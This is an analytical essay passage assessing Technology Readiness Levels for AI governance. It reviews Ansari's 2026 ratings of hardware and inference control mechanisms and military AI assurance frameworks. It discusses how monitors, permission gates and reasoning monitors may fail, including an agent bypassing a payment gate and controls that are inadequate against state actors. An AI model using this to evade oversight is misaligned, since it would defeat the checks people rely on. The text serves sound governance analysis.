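Organisations sometimes let developers rate their own work, because the person who built a technology often knows it best. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed 19 people at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and list several reasons such ratings may be too high: optimism, competition for resources, a wish to avoid scrutiny, and developers' awareness of what they have already spent. An engineering manager at John Deere said that when ratings inform the choice of a technology, whoever favours it "will interpret the TRL higher than everybody else".

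Funding rules can strengthen this incentive. The EU's Horizon 2020 research programme used TRLs to help decide which projects were eligible for funding, and EURAXESS notes that the ratings are self-declared and may differ between sectors. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, from the electronics industry body iNEMI, calls the ratings a subjective but expert view. None of these sources measures how much self-rating inflates a level, which would require independent raters to assess the same technologies.

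In *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*, Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016) asked 167 users which of 15 problems with the scale mattered most. The top four were integration, interfaces between components, changes to an existing system, and the maturity of the system as a whole. Subjectivity was not among them. They had invited about 5,370 members of a systems engineering society, as well as people in online groups, so the respondents may not be typical. Most worked in aerospace or defence.

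Still, the four problems match those of the payment gate. Organisations usually rate components one at a time, and many then give the whole system the lowest rating of any component. No component's rating would show whether the agent can bypass the gate altogether. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in formally verified systems were also in the connections between components.

Some researchers have tried to calculate a readiness level for a whole system by combining ratings of its components and the connections between them. John Deere abandoned one such method because the mathematics did not work. This isn't surprising, since TRLs are ranks. A technology at level 6 is more ready than one at level 3, but not necessarily twice as ready, so multiplying or averaging levels has no clear meaning.

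### What ratings predicted about cost and delay

The best evidence that TRLs predict anything comes from defence projects. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US programmes. Those whose technologies had reached at least level 7 by the start of system development finished almost on time and on budget. Among programmes with less mature technologies, development costs grew by 32 per cent on average and unit costs by 30 per cent, and schedules slipped by 20 months. A study of 37 weapon systems also found that guidance on technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns.

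Another study found no significant correlation between conducting a formal readiness assessment and either system quality or programme performance. These results are compatible, because mature technology may keep a project on schedule whether or not anybody formally assesses it. The programmes with mature technology may also have had easier goals, so maturity may not explain the whole difference in cost.

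The US Government Accountability Office published a guide to readiness assessment for acquisition programmes in 2016. *SMART* (2022), which cites the guide, says that such assessments can inform estimates of cost, schedule and risk. It also reports that other industries gained little from the NASA scale when they adopted it unmodified. The record in defence is a reason to ask for a TRL before signing a contract with a deadline, but it does not show that a mechanism at level 7 fails less often or resists attackers better than one at level 5.

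### Two taxonomies with the same labels

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, has published two taxonomies of AI governance mechanisms, each with 20 entries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) covers ways to monitor or control the chips that train AI models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) covers inference, the stage at which a trained model answers requests. Both papers rate each mechanism on a scale with the same four labels.

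| Label | Hardware paper (April 2026) | Inference paper (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | TRL 7–9: functional prototypes or production systems exist | A major provider has a commercial technical substrate in production |
| Near-term | TRL 4–6: needs engineering but no fundamental research | The substrate exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling up |
| Requires R&D | TRL 2–3: plausible, but no working prototype | Key components are missing and may take five to ten years |
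| Speculative | TRL 1: a concept with no clear path to implementation | An academic concept with no production-stage implementation |

A substrate is an existing product or feature on which somebody could build the governance mechanism. For example, a provider's billing records are a substrate for a regulator that wants to track how much computing each customer uses. The inference paper judges separately whether the finished mechanism would give reliable assurance or withstand an adversary. It describes its scale as identical to the one in the hardware paper, but its definition of "currently deployable" is easier to meet than a requirement for a working prototype of the mechanism.

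The difference could change a rating. Ansari's hardware paper labels on-chip metering, which would count a chip's calculations, as "requires R&D". Yet it reports that NVIDIA's H100 chip already contains counters for such calculations, designed for debugging. Under the inference paper's definition, those counters could plausibly qualify as a substrate in production, which would move metering from the third label to the first.

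Fifteen of the 20 inference mechanisms are rated currently deployable, including usage records, output filters, rate limits and permission systems for agents. The payment gate is one such permission system. The evidence for permission systems includes features that check whether an agent's request has the declared structure. A request to pay a dishonest supplier could pass such a check if every field was in the right format.

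The ratings rest mostly on documentation from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon). Ansari searched it by keyword to confirm that each feature appeared. Like Microsoft's list of the risks its Agent Governance Toolkit addresses, this search shows that features exist but not how well they work. Ansari warns in the abstract that assurance and resistance to adversaries "vary substantially".

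### Deployable against whom

Ansari assessed resistance to adversaries by crossing three levels of capability with four roles: a model's developer, its deployer, its user, and someone who modifies it. Ansari then rated every mechanism against each of the 12 resulting adversaries as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable.

| Adversary | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Low-capability user | 13 |
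| Medium-capability user | 6 |
| High-capability user | 3 |
| High-capability deployer, such as a state | 0 |

Against a state that runs its own models, 17 mechanisms are inadequate and three offer partial protection. Of the 15 with the top readiness rating, "currently deployable", 13 are inadequate. Most of the mechanisms depend on a platform that cooperates, and a state with its own computers doesn't need one. The rating can therefore support a claim that a willing company could start building a control today, but not a claim that the control would restrain another government.

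The count of 15 also depends on choices that the paper describes as open to argument. Four enforcement mechanisms, including agent permissions, have the top rating only against ordinary users and cooperative deployers, and Ansari accepts that a reader who prefers one unconditional rating would downgrade them. A fifth mechanism, reporting capability test results, qualifies only as unsigned reports that outsiders must take on trust. A second rater placed two more mechanisms one step lower. If all seven lost the top rating, eight would remain.

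### Seven mechanisms and two raters

The second rater was an engineer who had not worked on the paper. Ansari chose seven mechanisms at random, sealed the original ratings, and gave the engineer only their descriptions. The two raters agreed on five mechanisms. The engineer was one step more cautious about the other two, cryptographic signatures on agents' actions and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

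Ansari summarised the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that raters sometimes agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters agreed on five of the seven mechanisms. Ansari gave the top rating to five mechanisms, the second to one and the third to one, while the engineer gave the top rating to three, the second to three and the third to one. If they had assigned ratings at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on average in (5×3 + 1×3 + 1×1)/49 = 19/49 of cases. Kappa is therefore (5/7 − 19/49)/(1 − 19/49) = 0.53, which by a common convention counts as moderate agreement.

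The paper's main figure is a weighted kappa of 0.74, which counts as substantial agreement. The weighting penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The penalties for the two one-step disagreements add up to 2, whereas chance would give about 7.7, and 1 − 2/7.7 is 0.74. Weighting is reasonable for an ordered scale, and Ansari chose it before comparing the ratings. But with only seven mechanisms, one changed rating would move the figure by about 0.13, as Ansari also reports.

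A simpler comparison is more useful for the headline count. The engineer gave the top rating to only three of the five mechanisms that had received it from Ansari. Five is far too few to estimate how many of the 15 would keep the top rating if a second person rated them all, but both disagreements were about where the top rating begins, which determines the count. One was about whether it is enough for two of the four providers to sign some of an agent's steps, or whether the whole chain has to be in production. The other arose because showing a model's reasoning is easier than establishing that the reasoning is faithful.

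Agreement between the engineer and Ansari would not have proved the ratings correct anyway, because the engineer relied on Ansari's descriptions of the mechanisms and evidence. Nobody independently repeated the ratings against adversaries, so the zero for state-level deployers is also one researcher's judgement, although the argument for it is strong.

### Workload classification and on-chip metering

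The hardware paper rates workload classification as currently deployable in cooperative settings. This mechanism uses machine learning to recognise AI training from signals such as a computer cluster's power use and network traffic. Ansari cites evidence that classifiers trained on datasets such as records from MIT's Supercloud system identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model.

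This is better evidence than invented data because real computers produced the records. It supports the claim that a classifier can recognise training among jobs like those in the dataset when nobody is trying to hide it. As of April 2026, nobody had systematically tested accuracy against deliberate evasion, and Ansari rates a version that could withstand evasion lower, as near-term. Accurate results on a recorded dataset also look more like validation in a relevant environment than the operational demonstration that level 7 requires.

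Even without evasion, 95 per cent accuracy could produce many false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a cloud provider runs 100,000 jobs, of which 1,000 are AI training, and the classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of each kind. It flags 950 of the training jobs and 4,950 of the others, so only about one flag in six is correct. The flags might help the provider choose which customers to question, but they would be a poor basis for cutting off service.

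The inference paper gives the same name and number to a different mechanism, one that records which parts of a model handle each request. Ansari rates this mechanism near-term because no provider makes those records available. A policymaker who looked up "workload classification" in the wrong paper would get evidence about a different technology.

There is much less evidence for on-chip metering. One design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. The total would be less than 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. This arithmetic supports the claim that the design would fit on the chip, but it doesn't show that the meter would count correctly or resist tampering. Ansari also suspects that 40,000 transistors per block would be too few once designers add the necessary protections.

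As of April 2026, Ansari found no functional prototype of on-chip metering in the literature reviewed. Nobody had manufactured either of the two main designs or tested them against physical attack. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. In the terms used for the payment gate, accurate and tamper-resistant metering counts as specified. Ansari acknowledges that chip makers or intelligence agencies may have made unpublished progress, and that the ratings come from one author's reading, not a formal panel of experts.

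### The case for a scale, and a replacement for AI

Readiness scales are still useful, particularly when the rating is low. If on-chip metering is at level 2 or 3, a negotiator knows without studying the hardware that a treaty can't rely on it next year. Ansari draws the same conclusion and advises governments to fund research on such mechanisms instead of passing laws that assume they exist. A high rating is harder to interpret, because the reader has to find out which version somebody demonstrated, where, and against which adversaries.

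A shared scale also helps teams agree on when to hand over a technology, and it can force managers to acknowledge a risk. At BP, a project needs a report with 15 signatures to proceed with a technology below the required level. The signatories include engineers, independent verifiers and vice presidents. Without a required level, the project might go ahead without anybody having to defend the decision.

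For AI, some researchers want to add to the scale or replace it. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), the work of a group drawn from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, proposes two dimensions, readiness and trust. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, go further for military AI. They argue that an AI model could reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Their framework keeps the idea of stages but requires a system to meet a minimum standard on five criteria:

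- Alignment: it acts within its commanders' goals, rules and ethical limits.
- Justified confidence: test results give good reason to expect reliable performance, including under stress.
- Governance: somebody is accountable for it, controls its versions and monitors it in use.
- Data readiness: its training and test data suit the mission.
- Human readiness: its operators know how to use it and when to distrust it.

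Each criterion must be met separately, so a high score on one cannot make up for a failure on another. For the payment gate, assessing data readiness would involve checking whether the suppliers in the invented marketplace resemble the company's real ones, and assessing human readiness would involve checking whether managers read the requests they approve.

Under the framework, an assessor would still have to decide whether a simulator was realistic enough, because Browne and Bailey expect that justified confidence may take thousands of simulated missions. They also suggest that a system could pass the alignment gate if extensive tests showed no violations of certain constraints. Tests can't prove that the system will never violate them, and Browne and Bailey accept that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible.

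Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, would attach expiry conditions to test evidence. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, such as that a system stays the same after its test. AI agents weaken all eight because they can accumulate memory, choose new tools and work with untested agents. Passing every required test may therefore not give good grounds for a claim about how an agent will behave in use. Richard and colleagues think narrower claims, such as those about a limited set of missions, are still possible where suitable test methods are mature. They would treat deployment as a decision that someone has to keep renewing.

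Ansari's ratings would also benefit from expiry conditions. The inference paper relies on documentation from 22 May 2026 and says the ratings will need revision as products change. For the reporting of capability tests, it describes products from three providers, and one of these products, OpenAI's evaluation platform, was due to shut down on 30 November.
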